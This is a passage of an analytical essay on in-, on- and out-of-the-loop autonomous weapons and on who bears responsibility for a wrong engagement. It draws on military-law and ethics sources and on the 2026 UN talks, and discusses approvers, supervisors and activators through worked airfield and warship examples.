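# In-the-Loop, On-the-Loop and Out-of-the-Loop Weapons as Allocations of Responsibility

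## How the three configurations work and what responsibility means

Many modern weapons automate part of the work of shooting. A radar can pick out an incoming missile, and a computer can calculate where to intercept it and, in some systems, launch the interceptor. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners classify such weapons by the human's role in the loop, the cycle of sensing and deciding that ends in a shot. An in-the-loop weapon fires only if a human approves the engagement, meaning one use of force against one target or group of targets, from selection to impact. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself unless a supervising human stops it. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires after activation, and no human can or does intervene.

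Weapons have performed some tasks without human control since at least the Second World War, when the German Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing defences able to fire on their own under human supervision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists older weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a human pulling the trigger on each shot. They include the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missiles, and Harpy-class munitions, which hunt for radars.

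When one of these weapons hits the wrong target, people want to know who should be held responsible. The answer depends partly on how control is divided between human and machine, because that determines which person acted last before the shot and whether anyone had to act at all.

### One engagement, stage by stage

Suppose a battery of air-defence missiles guards an airfield, and an allied fighter is flying home towards it. The engagement has six stages: detect, identify, select, authorize, fire and assess. The radar detects an object and the computer begins to track it. To identify it, the computer compares its speed, height and course with stored criteria and looks for the coded radio reply that marks an aircraft as friendly. No reply comes, the fighter is descending steeply, and the computer wrongly classes it as an incoming missile. The system then selects this track as a target ahead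 of the others on the screen. Next a person authorizes the shot, unless the system can fire without authorization. The system fires an interceptor, which steers itself to the fighter and explodes. Afterwards the crew or the computer assesses whether the target is gone and whether to shoot again.

In all three configurations, the computer makes the same mistake in identifying the object, but a human's chance to catch it varies.

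That chance is smaller than "approve" might suggest, even for a human who consents to every shot. Scharre and Horowitz divide an engagement more finely than the six stages above, into tasks such as tracking, cueing (pointing out a possible target to an operator), prioritizing, timing the shot and homing. Machines do many of these tasks in weapons that nobody would call autonomous. In their example of an air-to-air engagement beyond visual range, the pilot cannot see the other aircraft or even a picture of it. A computer presents a track, typically from radar, and the pilot judges it by its altitude, its airspeed, the friend-or-foe signal and a general understanding of the situation. The pilot makes the decision, but mostly from information the machine supplied.

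When the battery is in-the-loop, it cannot fire until a human authorizes the shot. The screen shows a symbol marked as a missile, and the approver can compare the track with the flight schedule, call the control tower, or trust the symbol and press the button. If the approver trusts the symbol, the battery launches an interceptor that probably kills an allied pilot, and one identifiable person has consented to that particular shot.

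In the on-the-loop configuration, the authorization came earlier and in general terms. An activator, the commander or operator who authorizes an automatic mode or launches an autonomous weapon, has set the battery to fire at whatever meets its preset criteria. The supervisor watches the same symbol on the same screen, but the system does not wait for approval. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the supervisor knows which targets the system is engaging and can halt it, but makes no "positive decision" to engage any of them. They concede that the supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards. In the example, the supervisor might save a second fighter but not the first.

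In an out-of-the-loop configuration, nobody is at the screen, or the person there has no working way to stop the battery. Weapons of this kind already in service have mostly not resembled air-defence batteries. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches a wide area and dives into enemy radars when it finds them, so whoever launches it knows the class of target but not the particular one. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays two more recent cases from the war in Ukraine. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer described ten drones that lost their communications link and went on to find and attack Russian soldiers with onboard AI. In July a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders inferred that it had guided itself, because the wreck held a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna. Both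 accounts are claims from one side in the war.

Humans still play a part in the third configuration, but earlier. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026), an article on the ethics of such weapons, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that recognizes its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Whoever deploys it can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when farmers are not on their machines, and can set the criteria by which it picks targets. *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) separates direction (fixing what the weapon will do, from its programming to its battlefield orders), monitoring (watching what it does) and control (changing what it does in real time). An activator directs, while a supervisor monitors and controls. Scherer adds that during a combat mission, monitoring and control each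 need the other to work as a check. A supervisor has to be able both to see an error and to stop the shot.

### If the human does nothing

If the console shows the wrong symbol for a friendly fighter and the operator freezes, an in-the-loop battery holds fire and the fighter lands, while an on-the-loop battery fires and the fighter is lost. The operator's behavior is the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because of a setting that somebody chose beforehand.

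An approver's typical error is therefore to consent to a shot that should not have happened, while a supervisor's is to fail to stop one. These errors are reversed when the threat is real. If the symbol is right and a missile is heading for the airfield, an approver who freezes lets it through, while a supervisor who freezes does no harm and the dangerous mistake would be an overcautious veto. Militaries adopt the on-the-loop arrangement with real missiles in mind. Scharre and Horowitz explain that these systems are used where there is too little time for a human to approve each engagement and still defend effectively. The automatic mode protects the airfield from a slow approver, but it also exposes a misidentified aircraft to a slow supervisor.

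A wrong consent is also easier to establish afterwards than a wrong failure to act, because it leaves a trace, such as a button press at a recorded time. To show that a supervisor wrongly did nothing, an investigator has to show what the supervisor could have noticed, when, and what they could still have done about it. This depends on the veto window, which is the time between the moment a supervisor could see that an engagement is wrong and the last moment at which anyone could stop it. If the window is a full minute, silence looks like a choice or a lapse, but if there is no window, the supervisor had no chance to intervene.

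*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report critical of fully autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, includes in that category weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapons are effectively out-of-the-loop. The report cites a related worry from Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours developing autonomous weapons, that an operator could become a rubber stamp. This can also happen to a person whose approval is required. Someone who consents to everything the screen proposes, because there is no time to do otherwise, is in-the-loop by definition but adds almost nothing.

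If weapons are sorted only by what happens when no human acts, on-the-loop weapons belong with out-of-the-loop weapons, because both fire. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons sorts them in a similar way. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers human-supervised weapons. The supervisor's role is to stop a machine that is already acting, so there is a real human check only if the supervisor can intervene in time.

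### Which loop?

The definitions above are clear-cut because they treat the loop as a single engagement. People often use the terms without specifying what the loop covers, so the same weapon can have two labels at once.

The standard illustration is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The Centre for Military Ethics' *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence projects, describes how it is used. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out how to hit it. There is a human in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it covers only the homing.

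Some air-to-air missiles lock on to a target only after launch, carry no data about the particular aircraft they are chasing, and cannot be recalled. Scharre and Horowitz still class the engagement as in-the-loop because the pilot chose a specific target and used tactics to ensure that nothing else would be in the seeker's view when it switched on. This seems right, but it makes the label depend on the pilot's conduct as much as on the hardware. If a pilot fired the same missile into busy airspace to hit whatever it found there, it would be an out-of-the-loop weapon.

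Whether a person is in or on the loop can depend on which process is meant. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which slows the car by itself when something is ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving, including steering, but on the loop if it is keeping speed and distance, which the driver merely watches. The article applies the same reasoning to the US Air Force's plan for unmanned aircraft that fly alongside a piloted fighter, whose pilot would "call plays" for them. One reader may put that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

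Writers also define the terms differently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, reserve "in the loop" for a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. By that usage, the supervisor with a veto in the airfield example is in the loop. A reader who sees "in the loop" in a press statement has little way of telling which meaning the speaker intended.

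A weapon can also change configuration with no change to its hardware or software. DiNapoli quotes Brian Cox's remark that one system could work with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". For example, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the drone can carry out its whole mission by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on whether to engage. If so, a drone capable of on-the-loop use has been used in-the-loop, by design and by procedure. In the airfield example, the radar, software and interceptors stay the same when the activator turns the switch to automatic. The switch changes only what happens if nobody at the console acts, and the activator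 may be in another building when the fighter appears.

Wood, borrowing from the philosopher Sean Welsh, distinguishes the firing loop, where the rules are executed when the weapon shoots, from the policy loop, where those rules are set. An out-of-the-loop weapon has no human in its firing loop but several in its policy loop. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, would also treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

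Some specialists would rather drop these terms. Horowitz (2025), who had helped to define the three configurations ten years earlier, suggested in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for War on the Rocks, that it may be time to do so because talk of a loop falsely implies that a human is watching continuously. DiNapoli objects that the terms set no threshold for how good the human's involvement must be. Both objections are fair. The labels are still useful, but only for describing what a weapon does in a single engagement if no human acts. They do not specify how much the human knew or how much time they had.

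### Five senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is as ambiguous as "loop". It can have at least five meanings when a weapon kills the wrong person, and much disagreement about autonomous weapons comes from switching between them.

In the loosest sense, people are responsible for a harm if they helped *cause* it, and this can include many people. The engineer who wrote the identification criteria, the technician who missed a fault in the fighter's radio, the activator and the supervisor all contributed to the loss of the aircraft. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on when humans should certify or control such systems, cites a government investigation that found 130 causal human errors in a single military accident. Being one cause among many shows very little about who did wrong.

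A person may be responsible in the sense of having held a *duty*. People hold duties before anything goes wrong, and harm can occur even when they fulfil them. The supervisor has a duty to watch the screen, and the activator has a duty to ask whether friendly aircraft are due before switching to automatic. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, notes that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly demand any particular type or degree of human intervention. The minimum he sets is that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations. On that reading, the duty stays with the person, but the machine can leave them unable to fulfil it.

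*Blame* requires more than cause or duty. The person must have had a fair chance to do better and failed to take it through carelessness or something worse. *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, argues that commanders who cannot control a weapon, or at least turn it off, cannot bear responsibility for its errors. Wood would resist drawing too much from this. On his account, a person who blindly fires a gun into the air controls the gun and uses that control negligently, even though they cannot control where each bullet lands. The two positions can be partly reconciled. Losing control after launch excuses someone only if launching was itself reasonable, so judging blame means examining the earlier decision that made the shot automatic.

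Someone may face *punishment*, from a court or through military discipline. Whether they do depends on institutions as well as on what they deserve. A court needs an accused, an offence that fits the conduct, and proof. A blameworthy person may go unpunished because no offence covers what they did, and a scapegoat may be punished for what others did. *Losing Humanity* considers who could be held responsible for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon and finds every candidate unsatisfactory. It argues that holding the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that a robot cannot be punished.

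Finally, a state may owe *compensation*, even if no soldier has been found guilty. It can pay the family of the dead pilot, or another state, while insisting that its own crew did nothing wrong.

These kinds of responsibility can all fall on different people. Suppose the battery was in automatic mode, the supervisor had two seconds, and the activator had ignored a notice of returning aircraft. The faulty criteria and the missing radio reply were major causes of what happened. The supervisor had a duty to watch and fulfilled it. The activator deserves the blame, a court may find no chargeable offence, and the government pays compensation. The statement "the operator was responsible" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of responsibility.

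The table shows which person acts last in each configuration and whom people are likely to question first. For in-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons, this is the same person. For on-the-loop weapons, if nobody uses the veto, the activator acts last, but people are likely to question the supervisor first because the supervisor is the one at the screen.

| Configuration | Last human act before a wrong shot | Outcome if the human then does nothing | Person to whom it first points |
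|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-loop | The approver consents to this engagement | Without that consent, the weapon holds fire | The approver |
| On-the-loop | The activator switches on the automatic mode | The weapon fires unless the supervisor vetoes the engagement | The supervisor |
| Out-of-the-loop | The activator launches the weapon or switches it on | The weapon fires | The activator |

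## The view that whoever approves each shot answers for it

In-the-loop weapons need a person to approve each shot, which is one way to settle who answers for a wrong one. On this view, responsibility falls first on the approver, a named person who judged that target at that time, could have refused, and can explain the decision afterwards.

### A judgment about one target

Suppose the battery at the airfield was in-the-loop, and the approver pressed the button and the allied pilot died. An inquiry then has someone to question. Its members can ask whether she checked the flight schedule, why she did not call the control tower and why she trusted the symbol. She may have good answers, such as that the schedule listed no flight and the tower's line was dead. If so, she has accounted for the shot without deserving blame for it, and the pilot's family at least hears the reasons from the person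 who had them.

An automatic mode doesn't guarantee such a witness. The activator decided only about a category, such as anything fast and steep that sends no friendly reply, so when the fighter appears, nobody has decided anything about that fighter. General search warrants raised a similar problem. A judge who signs an ordinary search warrant relies on evidence the police gathered, much as an approver relies on the radar, but must still be satisfied about one particular house. A general warrant let officers search whichever houses they suspected. Somebody had signed it, but no judge had considered the case against any given household, and eighteenth-century English judges and the drafters of the American Bill of Rights rejected general warrants partly for that reason.

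Approval also settles, before anyone knows how the shot will turn out, who will have to answer for it. Many people contribute to a military accident (the case mentioned earlier involved 130 human errors), so an investigator who works backward from the accident can find fault almost anywhere, and the least powerful person may be the easiest to blame. An approver takes on responsibility in advance. She knows she will have to explain her decision, so she has a reason to check the schedule before she approves the shot.

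An in-the-loop battery fires only when the approver allows it, so each shot is something she did, and people find it harder to disown an act than an oversight. Others may share the responsibility, since the engineer who wrote faulty criteria and the commander who put an untrained approver at the console also had duties. The approver is the first to answer for the shot because she alone judged that target.

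### What the approver needs

The argument depends on the approver knowing enough about the target to judge it, having time to do so, and being free to refuse. If any of these is missing, the case for holding her responsible weakens, or responsibility shifts to someone else, even though her name is still in the log.

To judge a target, the approver needs the evidence behind the computer's label. If the console shows nothing but the word "missile", she can only accept or reject the computer's verdict. If it also shows speed, height, course and the lack of a radio reply, she can weigh that evidence and may notice that a steep descent also fits a fighter hurrying to land. This evidence also comes from the machine, so she still depends heavily on it, but she can compare it with a flight schedule that the computer doesn't have. She also needs to know what kinds of mistake the system tends to make.

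The operator's knowledge also has to remain accurate until impact. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. The operator answers for choosing the target. But in those 18 seconds a soldier might surrender or a civilian might walk into the blast area, and an operator who cannot call the drone off will have approved the strike under conditions that no longer hold. It seems fair to hold the operator responsible for what she could see when she approved the strike, and for the foreseeable risk that things would change.

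An approver's freedom to refuse depends more on the unit than on the console. If a commander orders the crew to approve every track marked as a missile and disciplines anyone who hesitates, the crew still presses the button, but the commander has made the decision and, by the reasoning of this view, should answer for it. Milder pressure can also limit this freedom. An approver who has to justify every refusal in writing, but never an approval, will probably refuse less often than she thinks she should.

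An approver needs time because judging a shot usually means checking something. A call to the tower might take half a minute, and a missile heading for the airfield might leave less than that. The approver then has to choose between risking a pilot and risking the airfield, and an inquiry ought to judge her by the odds as she could see them. A large number of targets can also leave too little time for checking. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 over that period would come to about 245 a day. The figure counts detections, not strikes, and doesn't include how many people checked them. Still, anyone approving strikes from a list that grows so quickly would have little time for each entry unless a great many people shared the checking.

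The main objection to this view is that approval can become a rubber stamp, because an approver who relies on the machine's classification may exercise no judgment of her own. *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report from Prompt Media, includes a warning that operators may come to validate a computer's recommendations automatically, without real control over the decision. It also describes Lavender and The Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generated lists of people and objectives to attack. It cautions against confusing them with autonomous weapons, though the same worry applies equally to them. A defender of approval can reply that the objection is to approval done badly. If a judge signs warrants without reading them, the remedy is to give each judge fewer warrants and more time for each. An approver could likewise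 be shown the evidence beside the target symbol, given fewer targets, and protected when she refuses. This reply works where a military can spare the extra seconds. Against a salvo of missiles it often cannot, and it must then accept empty approvals or give up approving each shot.

### Who wants a human decision

Of the organizations active in the debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, comes closest to this view. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the ICRC as saying it has for years urged states to keep humans in control of the use of force and never to leave life-or-death decisions to machines. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon or method of war should take the conduct of hostilities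 outside human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

Campaigners use similar language. In the joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots object to weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", and list the erosion of accountability among the dangers. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that "humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems".

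Most of these statements concern control, which is a looser idea than consent to each shot, and the proposals behind them are looser too. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The campaigners also want some systems banned and others regulated. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would in effect require a human decision before a weapon was aimed at a person, but a battery that fires by itself at incoming missiles could remain lawful within limits. The battery in the airfield case belongs in this regulated category, because it is built to hit missiles and kills the pilot by mistake. Even the strongest advocates of human decision would therefore not necessarily have required anyone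 to approve that shot.

### The Geneva principle

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons, mines and blinding lasers. A recurring principle in the talks is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. In *Box V* (2026), a March statement to the treaty's group of governmental experts, the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed that the group's draft text still included this principle. The draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control".

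Under this principle, no government or commander can escape responsibility by saying that the weapon made the decision. Someone in the chain of command must be responsible, but the principle does not specify who, or require anyone to approve each shot. Holding the approver responsible would satisfy it, but so would holding responsible the person who chose the criteria and switched the battery to automatic, or a senior officer who ordered the switch.

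The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized it for the preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic and unofficial transcript. He said the report includes a requirement of human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and explains how people exercise them. It also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life cycle. The risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That understanding would give an approver some of the knowledge they need, but his summary contains no requirement that a person consent to each engagement.

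The states in the consensus on control also disagree about what control involves. At the same meeting, Russia called human control important but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. A state taking that position could count a supervisor's veto, or the activator's choice of criteria, as sufficient control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. The report only set out elements for a possible future instrument, and the experts expressly left open what kind of instrument that might be.

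### What the November 2026 conference decided

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It agreed on a two-year process in which a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. It did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

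Some delegates objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, whose remarks appear in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

Many states wanted to go further. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists seven (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) that had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. By the campaign's own count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states supported such an instrument halfway through the conference. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed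 binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The conference's outcome changes little for the approval view for now, because it created no duty for a human to approve each shot. The experts could still propose such a duty during their two years, but any state that relies on automatic air defence could block its adoption.

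### The supervisor who approved nothing

On-the-loop weapons therefore stay in service, which is awkward for the approval view. If responsibility follows approval, a supervisor who approved nothing is responsible only for failing to stop the shot, a lesser charge than having chosen it. He isn't responsible even for that if the time to veto ran out before he could understand what the screen showed.

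A supervisor's silence can count as approval, but only under the conditions that make a button press count. He needs knowledge of the target, freedom to intervene and time to judge. If he recognizes the fighter, knows for a full minute that the battery is about to fire, and lets it, he has judged the target about as thoroughly as an approver would have. It would be strange to excuse him because the battery was set to fire without approval. If he has only two seconds and six other tracks on the screen, his silence does not show the same judgment.

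If the supervisor did not approve the shot, then perhaps nobody did. Supporters of approval can treat that as a reason to forbid the configuration, at least where the targets are people, which is close to what the campaigners want. They can also count the activator's decision as advance approval for whatever the battery later fired at, but then they accept something like a general warrant and give up the claim that approval concerns one target. Neither option makes the supervisor an approver, but an inquiry may treat him as one because he was at the console. He would then be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he had little control over.

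## The view that whoever switches on the automatic mode answers for it

When the airfield battery destroys the fighter in automatic mode, nobody has approved that shot. On this view, the person who switched on the mode answers for it, because they chose to let the battery operate without further human approval, knowing it would fire at whatever met its criteria.

The same reasoning covers a weapon that someone launches and cannot recall. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) rank weapons by degree of human control, on a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On the lowest step, a program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon, so any human judgment about such an attack has to come from those earlier decisions.

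### Judgments made in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers then teaching at the US Naval War College, give the fullest legal version of the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a reply to *Losing Humanity*. The law of armed conflict requires judgments that cannot be reduced to a formula, such as whether an attack's expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its expected military value. Critics reason that a machine cannot make such judgments, so a weapon acting alone cannot obey the law. Schmitt and Thurnher mostly accept that machines will be unable to make them for the foreseeable future, but they reject the conclusion because people can make the judgments in advance.

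Someone might decide, for instance, that destroying an enemy tank in heavy fighting is worth risking one civilian life but no more, and program that limit into the weapon. The weapon then estimates the likely harm and, if the estimate exceeds the limit, holds fire or refers the decision to a human. Because the weapon only compares its estimate with the limit, it was whoever set the limit who judged how much civilian risk destroying the tank justifies.

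For Schmitt and Thurnher, the "decisive juncture" comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. She has to know its range, the blast of its warhead and the values that other people have built into it. If she can adjust the limit to suit the situation, she should. If she can't, she has to decide whether the weapon would act lawfully in this place with the limit it has, and not use it if it wouldn't. They judge her decision by whether it was reasonable, which depends on how much of its surroundings the weapon can evaluate and how accurately, how fast those surroundings change, and how much doubt there is about what is a target.

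Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that humans are never really out of the loop and will always be accountable for using these weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the law on who bears responsibility has not caught up with weapons already in the field. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Schmitt and Thurnher identify whose decision an inquiry should examine, not whether a court would convict anyone for it.

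Their conclusion also depends on artificial intelligence not improving dramatically. They expect future weapons to adjust their own limits, for example by accepting more risk to civilians when they encounter a concentration of tanks. A commander who launched such a weapon would accept a rule for changing the limit without knowing what the limit would be when the weapon fired. The decision to launch would still be hers, but she would understand it less fully.

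### Authority on loan

Kevin Schieman, a philosopher who has taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, makes the moral case for this view in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues against Robert Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon.

He begins by distinguishing two senses of "autonomous". It can mean governing oneself, as a person who acts on their own values does, or having permission to act, as an agent does. He borrows this distinction from another philosopher, Heather Roff, and argues that these weapons are autonomous only in the sense of having permission, so responsibility lies with whoever gave it.

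Next he argues that soldiers have never been solely responsible for killing, because they fight for a political community and under commanders who direct them. His main case is Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Before the murders Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he stayed on duty. Schieman holds the chain of command at fault for leaving him there, and thinks it would have been negligent even if Green had killed nobody, so the commander's fault is more or less independent of the soldier's.

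From this he derives the rule that commanders of weapons that lack moral judgment must restrict where, when and how the weapons operate, so that the results are likely to be acceptable. A commander who uses a weapon in conditions it cannot handle makes the same kind of mistake as Green's superiors.

The comparison is most convincing when the activator had a warning, such as a report that the battery had misclassified a friendly aircraft the week before, and less convincing for a weapon with a clean record. If holding commanders to such a standard is unfair, Schieman is inclined to say "so much the worse for fairness", because only they can set the conditions for lawful killing. That is a good reason to give commanders demanding duties and make them explain themselves, but a weaker reason to blame a commander who carried out those duties carefully and was unlucky.

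### Six hours beside an air route

The activator's decision involves several choices, each of which makes particular errors more or less likely, so "she switched it on" describes it too briefly.

Suppose a warship's captain hears that a missile attack may come between noon and six in the evening, and she puts the ship's defences in automatic mode for the whole period. The system will fire at targets within 15 kilometres. A civil air route passes 30 kilometres to the north, with an airliner about every ten minutes. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that the US Navy's Aegis is a supervised autonomous weapon when it is in its Auto-Special mode. But according to Schieman, the Navy generally keeps fully automatic fire for last-ditch defence at close range, where an incoming missile flies very differently from a passing airliner.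 At longer range the system recommends targets and a human decides. The captain in the example uses automatic fire more freely than the Navy generally does.

The *place* determines how far an airliner can stray before it comes within range. At 900 kilometres an hour it flies 15 kilometres in a minute, so one that turned directly towards the ship would be within range a minute after leaving the route. A captain can foresee that storms or engine trouble may make a pilot do so. If she moved the ship 30 kilometres further south, the airliner would take three minutes. She could also confine the system to certain areas, an option that the US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes for autonomous weapons in general. Blocking automatic fire to the north would protect the airliners, but a human would then have to order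 fire at any missile from that direction.

A *duration* of six hours exposes about 36 airliners to the system, compared with six in a single hour. It also gives her information time to go out of date. The flight schedule she checked at noon may be wrong by five o'clock because of delays, and the crew will probably have changed over, so whoever is at the console may have missed her briefing.

The *target criteria* determine when the system could mistake an airliner for a missile. If it fires only at very low, very fast objects, it will not fire at an airliner at cruising height, but it will not fire at a missile diving from above either. If she adds objects that descend towards the ship without a friendly reply, the system can fire at the diving missile, but also at an airliner losing height with a dead transponder, the radio that identifies it. Schmitt and Thurnher say that if a weapon has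 sensors that can tell civilian aircraft from military ones, it would clearly be unlawful to use it with those sensors switched off where there may be civilian traffic nearby.

Her *rules of engagement*, the orders that say when the crew may use force, can require a radio warning before any shot. If she drops the warning to save time, the pilot of a lost light aircraft has no chance to turn away. She also can't enter the law into the system and leave it to comply. Schieman (2024) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following abstract rules is much harder for a machine than it looks, partly because the same words can mean different things in different settings.

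She also picks the supervisor. A tired or half-trained supervisor may miss the sign that a track is an airliner. A well-trained one who needs her permission to stop the system may spend the minute he has to act trying to reach her.

Finally, she decides *when to switch off*. If six o'clock is the only limit and the intelligence is found to be false at two, the ship could stay in automatic mode for another four hours with nothing to defend against, and about 24 airliners would fly past it in that time.

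The captain's first choice is whether to use the mode at all. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would be expected to do less harm to civilians without compromising the mission or seriously increasing the risk to its operator. If an approver on this ship would have had enough time to judge each track at 15 kilometres, the captain was wrong to switch on the automatic mode at noon.

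Suppose that at twenty past five a delayed airliner with a failed transponder turns south to avoid a storm, descends, and is hit. The terms "reckless" and "negligent" help in judging whether the captain was at fault. In a 2018 talk published by West Point's Modern War Institute, a military lawyer complained that debate about military AI neglects both. A reckless person disregards a known, serious and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. The captain was reckless if she had read the storm forecast and kept the broad criteria without good reason, and negligent if she never asked for a forecast. If she had moved south, narrowed the criteria and briefed both watches, she may have been neither. The lawyer leaves open whether relying on autonomy makes people more or less culpable. In this case it mostly changes which act to examine, since what she did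 at noon matters more than anything she did at twenty past five.

### A target she did not know about

One objection is that the captain never chose that airliner and did not know it existed. The US government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) recognizes this as a distinct way of using autonomy, in which the weapon engages specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, working with the ICRC, describes the general concern as a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences.

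The usual comparison is with a fire-and-forget missile such as the AMRAAM. Nobody doubts that a pilot who fires one at an aircraft is responsible for the hit, although the missile finishes the attack by itself. The comparison supports the captain's critics only weakly, because the pilot knew which aircraft he was attacking and she did not.

Minefields are a closer comparison. Whoever lays a mine at sea doesn't know which ship will meet it, or whether any will. Schieman's example is the Captor, a retired American mine that entered service in the late 1970s. Aircraft dropped it into the sea, and when it detected the right sound it released a torpedo that homed in on the target. The Navy claimed that the Captor could distinguish Soviet attack submarines from other traffic. Schieman assumes that, like every such system, it would sometimes have been wrong, and holds the commanders responsible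 for placing it where a mistake was least likely to kill civilians, with the risk in proportion to the importance of the objective. Commanders could know that a busy shipping lane was a bad place for the mine without knowing which ships would pass.

So the captain has to foresee kinds of error, not individual victims. The philosopher Seumas Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of weapons that learn need not rule them out under some restricted conditions. This also fits how the law treats expected harm. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unpredictably kills fifteen. The attack did not break the rule on proportionality if five deaths would not have been excessive.

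That reply has a drawback. If the captain answers only for what she could foresee, she has to explain a freak error but cannot be blamed for it. Schieman would probably say that such errors are rarer than commanders claim. He may be right, but the view does not guarantee that someone is to blame for every wrong shot.

### What happens after noon

Another objection is that a decision can be reasonable when someone makes it and unreasonable an hour later, for example if a ceasefire has begun. The Captor could recognize the sound of a Soviet submarine but could not determine whether there was still any reason to sink it. Schieman notes that soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can work out what their commander would want, and that nobody should trust a weapon like the Captor to do the same.

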